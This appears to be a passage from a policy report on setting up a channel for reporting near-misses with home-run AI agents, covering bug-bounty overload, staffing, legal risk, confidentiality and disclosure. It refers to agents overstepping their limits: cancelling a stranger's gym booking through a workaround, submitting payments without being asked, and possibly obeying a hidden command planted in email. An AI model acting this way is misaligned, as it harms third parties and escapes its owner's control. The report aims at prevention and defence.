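The curl project ran a bug bounty from 2019 until the end of January 2026 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, more than 15 percent of reports were real in earlier years, but less than 5 percent were in 2025. Many reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that did not exist. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

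Ending the bounty seemed to work at first. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", though he could not tell whether this was because the payments had ended or because curl had changed reporting platforms at the same time. Reports then picked up again without any reward, and they were much better. The share that were confirmed vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16 percent, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a workload that worried his wife.

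As of October, there had been practically no slop since spring, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop*, but all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI. About ten reports arrived daily for several days that month, according to Stenberg's email of October 24, 2026. The team decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public from October 26 so that more people could help.

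A batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, shows what these reports are now like. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team judged that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the weakness it described. Most of the findings were therefore accurate and worth fixing, but nearly all overstated the danger. The team received another 25 in early December and put them off until after its next release, according to Stenberg's email of December 5, 2026.

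Google had a worse experience than curl. On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which may explain much of the difference.

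This suggests that offering no reward will discourage invented reports to a near-miss channel but will not keep the volume down. Accurate reports may even be more tiring to review, because reviewers can't dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg's talk quotes a calculation by Contrast Security, which sells security software, about an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour. A near-miss channel has one defence that curl lacks: it can accept only events that really happened to somebody, and ask for the trace.

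### What the remedies do to a first-time reporter

Projects have tried several ways to reduce the flood, and most of them are hard on someone with no record and a single report.

| Remedy | Example | Effect on an honest first-time reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Node.js requires a minimum score on HackerOne | Shuts out anyone without a score |
| Deposit or fee | Ethereum charges a non-refundable fee | Costs money, with nothing to gain |
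| Required proof | GitHub wants a working demonstration | Often impossible for an event seen once |
| Automated screening | HackerOne's agents close clear-cut reports | No extra work, but a machine may reject an unusual report |
| Limit per person | curl allows two open code proposals each | Almost none |

Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, introduced its score requirement after a surge of poor reports over the 2025 holidays. Since February 2026, new researchers without a score have had to contact the security team through a chat workspace, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A determined amateur could do that, but many amateurs would give up. Merely lowering a bad reporter's score achieves little, because the person can open a new account. One participant on curl's mailing list (2025) called it disrespectful to accept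 a report and then close it because of the sender's reputation.

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, requires reporters to destroy a small amount of currency before they can submit. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen proposes a gentler version, a deposit of about $100 that earnest reporters get back even if they are wrong. This could work for a bounty, where a successful report pays much more than the deposit. But a builder who wants to warn others about a failed payment has no reason to risk $100. Stenberg has rejected fees for curl because they would exclude some people with real findings, and because refunds and international payments create work.

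Asking for proof is fairer, and GitHub's *Raising the bar* welcomes newcomers who supply it. But this requirement filters out fewer reports than it used to because, according to Stenberg, producing a working demonstration now takes "just a prompt or two". CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google started asking for stronger proof in March but still had to close its programme to these reports in October. A near-miss channel should accept a trace instead of a demonstration.

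Automated screening is probably unavoidable at high volumes. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes the third quarter of 2026 as the company's busiest and its fastest for triage, with agents closing clear-cut reports. HackerOne also made identity checks compulsory for bounty programmes, which would put off a builder who fears embarrassment. Near-misses are often odd, and a filter is most likely to misjudge odd reports. Software could safely group duplicates and order the queue, but a person should look at a report before the channel rejects it.

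Asking people to declare their use of AI does not help much. Curl tried it, and LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. The best combination for amateurs is probably a limit of a few open reports per person plus a request for the trace. Someone could evade the limit with extra accounts, but it would not affect a builder with one near-miss to report.

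### How many people the work would take

Nobody knows how many builders would report, so any staffing estimate depends on its assumptions. A low estimate is 70 reports a year, which assumes that there are a million builders and that they report about as rarely as hobby drone flyers. A high estimate is 3,650 a year, which assumes that every day brings as many reports as curl received on its worst days in October.

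Suppose also that a first assessment takes four hours, roughly what Stenberg's figures imply, and that one report in five needs another 20 hours for reruns, contact with suppliers and a public warning. The average report then takes 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 hours. One full-time analyst can spend about 1,500 hours a year on reports.

| | Low rate | High rate | High rate with fast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
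| Reports a year | 70 | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Average hours per report | 8 | 8 | 2.75 |
| Total hours | 560 | 29,200 | about 10,000 |
| Full-time analysts | 0.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |

The last column assumes an analyst can handle 70 percent of reports in half an hour each, because software has already grouped duplicates and checked the traces for obvious errors.

In practice, even the low rate requires at least two people, so that one can spot urgent danger when the other is ill. The number of reports can also differ greatly from the average. Stenberg's email of November 21, 2026 counted eight reports in a week, about a ninth of the rate four weeks earlier, on the days with ten reports each. A channel could start with two part-time analysts and arrange outside help before it needs it.

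### Who can fix which part

The analyst should send a report to whoever can prevent the bad outcome for the most people soonest, even if the cause lies elsewhere. Case D should therefore go first to the maintainers of the agent software.

| Where the cause lies | Who can act | What they can do | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The model's maker, or the site that hosts the file | Train a better version, or attach a warning | Everyone who keeps the old file |
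| Agent software | Its maintainers | Add a check, an approval step or a stop command | Owners who do not update |
| An add-on | Its author, or the site that distributes it | Repair or remove it | Owners who have already installed it |
| The builder's settings | The builder, or the maintainers who chose the default | Withdraw a permission, or ship a safer default | Owners who keep the old settings |

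The usual problem at this step is that each party blames another, as three companies or projects could in case B. An analyst will probably get further with a narrow request, such as "Can you require approval before the agent changes someone else's booking?", than by asking who was at fault.

The analyst should also set a date to follow up. Curl, a diligent project that had asked for Anthropic's scan, still had eleven bugs to fix two weeks after receiving the findings. A volunteer with a small agent project may take much longer, or forget.

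### When nobody can patch the cause

When nobody is available to fix an open-weight model, or people keep using old copies, the reporting channel can still reduce the danger in other ways.

It can publish a warning that describes something owners can check. For example, "Check whether your agent can submit a payment form while you are asleep" gives the owner a five-minute task and applies to every model, whereas "This model may misuse payment tools" is hard to act on.

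It can ask the makers of agent software for safer defaults. These protect people who never read warnings, but usually only in new installations. To protect existing owners, a maintainer must either change their settings in an update, which may break set-ups that people rely on, or have the software prompt each owner once to choose whether to keep the old setting.

Notices inside the software could reach the rest. The channel could publish a list of hashes of models with known problems, and the agent software could download the list and check it against the model on the owner's computer. Nobody else would learn which model the owner runs. The check would miss altered copies, because even a small change to the file produces a different hash. Frequent notices would also annoy people, so the channel should reserve them for the highest-ranked reports.

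### Why the reporter needs a reply

Under curl's vulnerability disclosure policy, a member of the security team confirms that a human has seen each report, and the team explains any rejection. In 2025 the first response came within an hour on average, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). The team also reconsiders a rejection if someone argues convincingly against it, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

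A near-miss channel could promise an acknowledgement from a person within three working days, then a message about how it ranked the report and who received it, and another when something changes or the channel stops pursuing the report. The analyst can also use the acknowledgement to ask for the trace before the software deletes it and to tell the builder which permission to withdraw in the meantime.

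Replies also affect whether people report again. Some railway companies left NASA's confidential reporting system because they thought it was ineffective. A hobbyist who hears nothing back has even less reason than a company to think that a report achieved anything. Curl's experience is more encouraging. Since the team began handling most vulnerability reports in public, newcomers have found more ways to help, and by late November the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, a record. Stenberg gives AI tools part of the credit, so openness can't explain all of it.

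Replying mainly takes analysts' time, and a stock reply that ignores the details may be worse than a short delay. For case D, a three-sentence reply would be enough. It would say that a fresh copy of version 1.8.2 also submits forms without asking, that the maintainers now have the report, and that the builder should keep the original emails until someone has checked them for a hidden command.

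## Confidentiality and protection for the person who reports

An analyst needs a way to contact the builder who filed a report, whether to ask for a trace or to explain what came of the report. The same contact details could lead a company's lawyers or the police to the builder, so builders whose agents did something wrong will want to know who can learn their names.

### Bans, claims and ridicule

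A builder who reports a near-miss with an API model could lose their account. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models to break into other people's systems, and an agent can do that without being told to. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) said that AI companies were implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrated safety flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. UK and EU consumer law restricts terms that let a company end a contract without notice, but it makes an exception for serious grounds, which would probably include a break-in. A ban is mostly a nuisance, since other companies sell similar models, and builders who run open-weight models at home don't need an account.

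People whom the agent harmed could also sue. Experts interviewed for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say the most obvious target in the United States would be the company that created the agent. Few hobbyists have enough money to be worth suing. But in California they could not escape liability simply by arguing that the agent acted on its own. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, describes a new state law that generally bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, and a builder may have done all three.

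In the EU, people can claim compensation if a breach of data protection law harms them. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, cover software but exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. Most near-misses are therefore unlikely to lead to a claim, because they cause little or no loss.

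People who report are far more likely to be ridiculed than sued, as Yue and Bird found. People in the UK and the EU can ask a search engine to remove outdated results about them, but Americans have no general right to this. A reporting channel can prevent most of the embarrassment by leaving names out of what it publishes.

### When the agent enters someone else's system

Case B is harder because the agent changed a stranger's booking on a company's computer. Gupta (2026) reports in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* that neither the gym member nor anyone else had made a formal complaint by mid-August, and that nobody involved is clearly liable under Australian law. Liability might differ in other countries.

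The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires proof that a person acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. The law firm Alston & Bird considers three scenarios. A user who orders an agent to hack is as guilty as one who hacks with any other tool. If an agent does something nobody could have anticipated, criminal intent is hard to prove. If a user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court may ask how foreseeable the intrusion was. Deliberately avoiding knowledge of what the agent does (wilful blindness) can count as knowledge.

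Case B is closest to the vague instruction. Before Bird asked about the waitlist, the agent had told him about one way around the booking rules, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026). A prosecutor could argue that someone in his position should have expected another workaround. But he asked a question rather than ordering a cancellation, and then tried to have the cancellation reversed, so it would be hard to prove that he knowingly took part. As of July, no court had decided a criminal CFAA case about autonomous hacking by an agent.

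A civil ruling in August may have made matters worse for users. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for its customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The agent's requests went through the user's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. OpenClaw on a home computer works in much the same way. The ruling is preliminary, does not make the user's access unlawful, and leaves room for a different result with more autonomous agents. Still, a maker could cite it to argue that the agent's actions at the gym were the owner's.

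A civil claim under the CFAA also requires at least $5,000 of losses in a year. A gym class costs far less, but the cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards the total, and 20 hours of an outside specialist's time at $250 an hour would reach the threshold.

A 2022 US Department of Justice policy directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as access "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. An agent trying to get a place in a gym class doesn't meet that definition, even if it describes the cancellation as a test. Another part of the policy is more useful to an honest builder because it focuses on people who knowingly bypassed a restriction and rules out charges based only on a breach of a website's terms.

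The protection is limited, however. Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned that civil liability might remain, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* questioned how far researchers could rely on the policy. The department has archived the announcement with a warning that it may be outdated. In June 2026, an executive order directed the department to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, including activity by autonomous agents.

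In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who know at the time that they have no authorisation, and an owner surprised by their agent's actions would not have known. The Act has no defence for good-faith research, though a minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering one. Prosecutors apply a general public-interest test to each case. EU countries must punish intentional unauthorised access that bypasses a security measure, and intentional interference with data, at least when the case is not minor. The booking software had no check to bypass, and one lost place in a queue is surely minor, but national laws can be stricter. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for and report vulnerabilities if they meet certain conditions, including promptly notifying the authorities.

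A single surprise therefore looks unlikely to lead to a conviction in any of these places. A second event would put the builder at greater legal risk, and a report of the first could become evidence. Alston & Bird points out that ignoring earlier warnings or knowingly granting excessive permissions could affect how a court judges intent. Suppose the builder in case D reports the failed payment, then logs in again and changes nothing else, and a month later the agent pays a stranger. The report would show that the builder knew about the danger, whereas it would show care if the builder had withdrawn the permission instead.

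Someone whose agent has entered another system should stop the agent, save the trace and speak to a lawyer before sending a signed report. They should not repeat the event on the live system to check what happened, because the second entry would be deliberate.

### Anonymous, confidential and open reports

| | Anonymous | Confidential | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Only if the reporter returns to a coded mailbox | Yes, until the channel deletes the contact details | Yes, from anyone |
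| Checks against fabrication | Mostly limited to the trace | The trace, a conversation and the reporter's own account records | The same, and outsiders can challenge the account |
| Rewards | Difficult, since the payer normally needs a name | Possible | Possible, with public credit |
| Protection from a subpoena | The channel has no name to give, but the trace or connection logs may reveal one | None without a law, until the channel deletes the name | None |

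A coded mailbox gives the reporter a random password when they submit the report. They can use it later to read and answer the analyst's questions without giving an address. This works for careful people, but the analyst can't reach someone who loses the password or never returns, and often needs the trace within days.

A confidential report that later becomes anonymous, as at NASA, seems best for most builders. Builders should still be able to report anonymously from the start in cases like B, where they may reasonably want no name on file. Open reporting is best for someone who wants credit and has little to fear, such as a researcher who found a flaw using a dummy account.

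The channel must also decide what to tell the companies that can fix the problem. GitHub's bounty program has a good rule for this. It gives a third party identifying information about a researcher only with the researcher's written permission. Before sharing even non-identifying details from a report, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit to not taking legal action. A near-miss channel could ask the booking company in case B for the same commitment. If the company refused, the analyst would have to choose between warning it anyway and leaving every member's booking open to tampering. The channel should tell reporters in advance which it will do.

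### Why a promise may not survive a court order

The people who run a reporting channel can promise not to volunteer the name of someone who reports a near-miss, but that promise doesn't bind a court. They could still receive a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce documents or give evidence.

A court can override a promise of confidentiality, even a sincere one. Interviewers for a Boston College oral history project promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their recordings would stay secret until they died. In 2011, the US government subpoenaed the college at the request of British authorities investigating murder, and American courts ordered it to hand over some of the interviews. Near-misses with hobbyist AI agents are far less serious than murder, but the people who collect reports of them may also lack the legal power to keep such a promise.

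Legislators can give such promises legal force. Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, proposes a voluntary national system for AI reports and argues that creating it by law would allow strict guarantees of confidentiality. Contributors could reveal their identity to the staff and nobody else. Several existing laws already protect safety or security reports, but few would help a hobbyist:

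| Law | What it protects | Would it cover a builder's near-miss? |
|---|---|---|
| US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Healthcare providers' safety reports, against most subpoenas | No |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Sharing of technical signs of an attack, including by individuals | Perhaps, if case D involved a hidden command |
| US law of 2022 on incidents in critical infrastructure | Reports to CISA, against use in lawsuits | Almost never |
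| EU's NIS 2 Directive | Anonymity, on request, for people who report vulnerabilities to a national CSIRT | Only if there is a vulnerability |
| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Confidential handling of voluntary reports, including those from individuals | Yes, if the Act covers the software |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress briefly revived it, so a reporting channel should not depend on it. The Cyber Resilience Act is the best match, but it does not stop the police from investigating a crime. The aviation rule that keeps NASA's reports out of FAA enforcement binds only the FAA, so it does not stop a private company from suing a pilot.

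NASA protects reporters more reliably by not keeping their names for long. A channel without a supporting law can do the same by storing contact details separately from reports, keeping no connection logs, and deleting the details on a fixed date, perhaps 14 days after the analyst finishes. It has to set this schedule before anyone demands the records, because destroying them after a subpoena arrives can be a crime. Until it deletes the details, the channel can honestly promise only that it will not reveal a reporter's name unless a court forces it to.

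### Why whistleblower laws rarely help

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from their employers. They forbid employers from dismissing or demoting someone for reporting a danger, and they provide a remedy if this happens. An independent builder has no employer in the matter and may face different harms, such as a ban from an API or a lawsuit from a stranger.

The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers. Robusto similarly asks for protection against retaliation by "current or former employers". The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers the self-employed, volunteers and unpaid trainees, but only if they learned the information in a work-related context and it concerns a breach of certain EU laws. Those laws have included the AI Act since August 2026. A freelancer who sees a client's unlawful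 hiring agent misbehave might qualify, but not for a report about the agent that sorts their own household bills.

Extending these laws to hobbyists would achieve little unless legislators also changed the kinds of retaliation they forbid. A useful rule would forbid suppliers from closing a builder's account in retaliation for an honest report, whether or not the builder has an employer.

### Safe harbors cover research, and most near-misses are accidents

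A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who act in good faith under stated conditions. HackerOne (2026) introduced the most developed one for AI, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over the authorised work.

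HackerOne also recommends that safe harbors in general protect researchers by default, without requiring them to accept terms first. It also says a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection after the event. These points would matter to a builder, who is unlikely to have read any terms before the agent misbehaved.

But the framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Anthropic adopted it, someone could safely use a mock website to test whether Claude would cancel other people's bookings, but Anthropic could not authorise anyone to access the gym's real website. The booking company could adopt its own safe harbor, but HackerOne uses the Department of Justice's wording to define security research, including "solely", so Bird's request for a better place in the queue would not qualify.

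The safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed would protect good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and punitive account bans, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Users of API models most need the protection from bans, but an evaluator is someone who set out to evaluate. A builder who was asleep when the agent tried to pay a bill had no research plan, test account or rules of engagement to follow.

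GitHub comes closer by promising not to take legal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy, but the accident has to happen during research on GitHub. None of the safe harbors described here clearly protects someone whose agent broke a rule while doing a routine task.

Builders can still use a research safe harbor after a near-miss if they recreate it with dummy accounts and a system they are allowed to test. The reruns are research even though the first run was not.

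### A substitute for aviation's waiver

An API company cannot suspend a pilot's certificate, but it can close an account, so it could offer builders something like the FAA's waiver. It would promise not to suspend or close an account because of an event that the owner had reported in time. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- The owner reported the event within ten days of noticing it.
- The owner had not asked for the harmful act or told the agent to ignore restrictions.
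- The owner stopped the agent and withdrew the permission involved before running it again.
- The owner had not had a waiver for the same kind of event in the previous year.

The company could still block an agent while it is causing harm, because doing so stops the harm and doesn't punish the owner. The waiver should also apply if the company's own filters detected the event first. Otherwise, a builder who suspected that the filters had already detected it would gain nothing by reporting.

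The reporter would need proof of having reported. A channel could issue a dated receipt with a random code, digitally signed so that nobody could forge it. The reporter would show it only if the company threatened a ban. The company could confirm that the receipt was genuine without seeing the report, and the channel could still delete the reporter's name as planned.

The main objection to protecting people who report is that it would shelter recklessness. Someone could give an agent every password they own, leave it running for a week and file a report whenever it hurt somebody. The risk of dying in a crash discourages pilots of crewed aircraft from being reckless, but people who build agents at home lack that check because their agents may hurt only others.

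The conditions partly address this. The operator in case C would not get a waiver, because the agent had instructions not to stand down. Neither would someone who kept the dangerous permission. The waiver would cover only the company's own penalty, so victims could still sue and prosecutors could bring charges. But it is hard to distinguish carelessness from recklessness. Yue tested her agent on a small inbox before giving it the real one, which is more care than many people take, and it still went wrong. A company that applied the rule strictly would lose reports from people like her.

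Letting people keep their accounts in exchange for reports seems worthwhile when an event caused little or no harm. Closing an account protects few people, because the owner can switch to another company's model the same evening, and the first company then learns nothing about what its model did. After serious harm, the company should be free to act.

The waiver does not help someone who uses an open-weight model at home, and an API company cannot waive a gym's claim. A channel could arrange an hour of free legal advice for those builders. The Department of Justice could also extend its policy to say that reporting promptly and trying to limit the damage count against charging someone whose agent exceeded its instructions. This would give a frightened person a reason to report, though it would not promise immunity.

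### Removing identities from a trace

A trace can contain much of someone's private life, and deleting the owner's name at the top does very little to protect it. The builder can remove the most dangerous material before sending the trace, and the channel should then prepare a more heavily redacted version for anyone else who sees it.

1. **Copy the trace and keep the original.** An analyst may need to check whether a gap was there from the start. The original should stay encrypted on the builder's computer.
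2. **Replace passwords and keys, then delete them from the copy.** Anyone who has seen a working key can use it, so the builder should cancel it first. Keys also appear in web addresses, cookies and error messages.
3. **Give each person and account a consistent label.** If "Account 1" appears on the bill and "Account 2" in the payment form, an analyst can see that the agent tried to pay somebody else. Blacking out both numbers would destroy that evidence.
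4. **Clean file paths and hidden data.** A path often includes the owner's username. Attachments may record an author or a location, and code may contain an email address.
5. **Cut other people's messages.** A note such as "email 4, about a school trip, 300 words" is usually enough. Any email that might contain a hidden command should go to the analyst separately and in encrypted form.
6. **Shift the dates and round the amounts.** Moving every time by the same number of hours keeps the order and the intervals.
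7. **Rewrite the owner's own words for publication.** Prompts and standing instructions have a recognisable style, and the owner may have posted similar sentences elsewhere.
8. **Search the result for every name, address and number that should be gone.** Someone should then read it.

Some people replace account numbers with hashes, the short codes also used to identify model files. This is unsafe for short numbers. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer that tries ten million a second can test them all in ten seconds and find the match. Random labels avoid this problem because they aren't computed from the account number.

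Software can do most of the searching for identifying details, preferably on the builder's own computer, since pasting the trace into an online AI service would send the private data to another company. But software is likely to miss something in a long trace. If a trace contains 300 identifying details and a program has a 99 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance that it catches them all is only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰).

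Ordinary technical facts can also identify someone when put together. Suppose 20,000 people use a certain agent program. If one in 20 of them runs a particular altered model, one in 50 uses a certain add-on and one in 20 lives in the same region, the expected number who match all three is

20,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1.

An analyst needs to know the exact model and add-on to find the fault, so the restricted copy should keep both. The public version can replace them with "an open-weight model with a document reader".

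The maker of an API model can identify a builder more quickly if it still holds the original prompts, because it could search its logs for one sentence from the trace and find the account. A channel that wants to protect the builder from a ban should describe the behaviour to the maker in its own words, or get the maker to promise a waiver before sharing the trace. Paraphrasing deprives the maker of some useful evidence, which is another reason for it to offer the waiver.

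De-identifying a report can also make a rerun unreliable, because a model may treat "Person 1" differently from an ordinary name. The analyst should replace such placeholders with invented names and numbers in the same form as the originals.

### Duties to the other people in the trace

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely kept, exempts purely personal or household activity, so it normally doesn't apply to someone sorting their own mail, with or without an agent. But in 2003, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's highest court ruled that this exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who described her colleagues on a public web page. A builder who publicly posts an unedited inbox trace could be in the same position. It is less clear whether the exemption covers sending the trace privately to a reporting channel, which is a good reason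 to remove other people's messages first.

The channel itself has the full duties of an organisation that handles personal data. It needs a lawful reason to handle the data, most plausibly a legitimate interest in preventing harm that outweighs the intrusion. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. It must normally inform people whose data it receives from somebody else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Handling messages about health, religion or sexuality needs stronger justification. The United States has no general federal equivalent of these rules, and state privacy laws mostly bind businesses.

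Replacing names with labels does not end these duties while the channel keeps a list that links the labels to real names. The data remain personal for whoever holds that list, so the channel should delete both the list and the contact details.

### Details that would help an attacker

Some reports would be dangerous to publish even with every name removed, because they contain a working request to a booking system or the exact text of a hidden command. An analyst can usually write a warning that leaves those details out. For example, owners can immediately act on the advice "Require approval before your agent submits a payment", and an attacker learns almost nothing from it.

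How long the channel should withhold the rest depends on who has to act. For a hosted service like the one in case B, the channel can publish the details soon after it confirms the repair, because members have nothing to install. If the company does not respond, CERT/CC's usual 45 days is a reasonable limit. After that, the channel could describe the weakness but leave out the working request.

Software on people's own computers needs a longer wait, since many owners update late. If half of the remaining owners update every two weeks, about 23 percent still have the old version 30 days after the fix, and 5 percent after 60 days. Thirty days is a sensible minimum for an ordinary flaw, but sixty would be better for one that lets a stranger take money. Waiting much longer protects fewer and fewer people, and the updated code may already show attackers what was wrong.

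An open-weight model may never get a fix, so a rule of publishing only after a patch could keep the details secret forever. The channel could give the makers of agent software 45 days to add an approval step, then publish a full description of the behaviour. It should still share any text that reliably triggers the behaviour only with people working on defences.

The channel has little reason to withhold details of case A, because no attacker was involved and owners need to know that a summary can leave out their instructions. If case D involved a hidden command, the channel should warn owners on the first day and send the exact text privately to the makers of agent software and email filters.

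Publishing that text could also expose the builder. An attacker can put a different code in each copy of an email and record who received which one, so a published copy might reveal who reported it. The analyst should remove such codes, leave out the date and, if the danger is not too urgent, wait until a second person has reported the same email.

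## Who should run such a channel, and what its reports can show

Builders will believe a channel's promises only if they trust whoever runs it. The plausible candidates are a government standards agency, an industry exchange, an existing non-profit database, a security coordination centre such as CERT/CC, and an agent project or its users. None of them runs a channel designed for near-misses with agents that people run at home.

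### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system in terms of seven choices, which the right-hand column applies to builders.

| Dimension | Options | What would suit builders |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
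| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Builders and people their agents affect, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of event | Safety, security or rights | All three, since a builder often can't tell which it was |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, situation, near-miss or harm | Mainly near-misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
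| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with anonymity on request |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with whoever can fix the cause, and public warnings |

A "situation" is a hazard in conditions where it could do harm, such as the agent in case D once its browser was logged in to a payment service.

Who should run a reporting channel depends mostly on its policy goal. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim both to hold people accountable and to learn from their mistakes, because people will not volunteer mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Regulators therefore tend to run mandatory reporting by companies, while agencies without regulatory powers run voluntary systems. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad.

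A non-regulator has less power to act on reports. Wei and Heim cite evidence that reports from the public to regulators improve product safety, especially when the regulator can act on them. If the booking company in case B ignored a warning, a non-regulator could only publish the warning or pass it to someone with more power. That limit seems acceptable for near-misses, since few builders would report to an agency that could penalise them.

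### A standards agency: the Ross, Hurd and Beyer bill

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced in June 2026, would give NIST a voluntary programme for collecting and tracking AI flaws. The House Science Committee sent it to the full House by 29 votes to 0. The House does not appear to have voted on it since, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. A 2024 predecessor got no further than committee approval, according to Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024).

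The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw in a way that would suit builders well. A flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm, so all four cases arguably fit. The bill would require NIST to create a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one, and NIST could let a university or research institution maintain it.

The bill is much weaker on incidents, and it does not mention near-misses. NIST would only have to convene interested parties to "consider" a process for tracking incidents and to assess whether tracking them would be useful and worth the cost. Within three years, it would report to Congress and recommend ways for companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies to share information, but the list leaves out private individuals. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross likewise describes a programme through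 which "AI developers" disclose vulnerabilities in their models. NIST could accept reports from hobbyists, but the bill does not require it to, and it offers people who report incidents neither confidentiality nor legal protection.

Like NASA, NIST has the advantage of not regulating the companies concerned, but it is part of the Department of Commerce. A separate House bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require designated developers of high-capability models to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation. If both bills passed, the same department would run the voluntary programme and punish companies that failed to report. The FAA avoided this problem by handing ASRS to NASA, which is outside the FAA's own department.

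The cost would be modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that the earlier bill would require three employees at $250,000 each per year and cost $3 million over five years. Under that bill, NIST would plan a process for incident reports but not operate one. At the same cost per person, two analysts would cost $500,000 a year, and the 6.7 analysts needed for ten reports a day, with fast screening, would cost about $1.7 million.

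Congress may still not provide the money. In June, the House Science Committee also advanced a bill to put the federal AI standards office into law, at the session covered by Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to the committee, the bill's sponsor withdrew amendments that would have raised the office's authorised funding to $100 million and let it hire enough technical experts. NIST's backlog in the National Vulnerability Database is another warning, because it built up even though much of the software industry relies on the database.

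### An industry exchange: SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would put the industry in charge. The Open Secure AI Alliance published the draft guidelines for it on August 4, 2026, about a week after the alliance formed. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

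According to Axios, the draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers to take part. Government agencies could observe but would have no control. A serious amateur might qualify as an independent researcher, but someone whose agent sorts household bills would probably never apply.

Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near-misses. Case B would qualify even though Bird did not order any cancellation, because the draft rules apply regardless of intent. Case A is doubtful because the agent stayed inside its owner's mailbox. Case D depends on which near-misses the final rules include.

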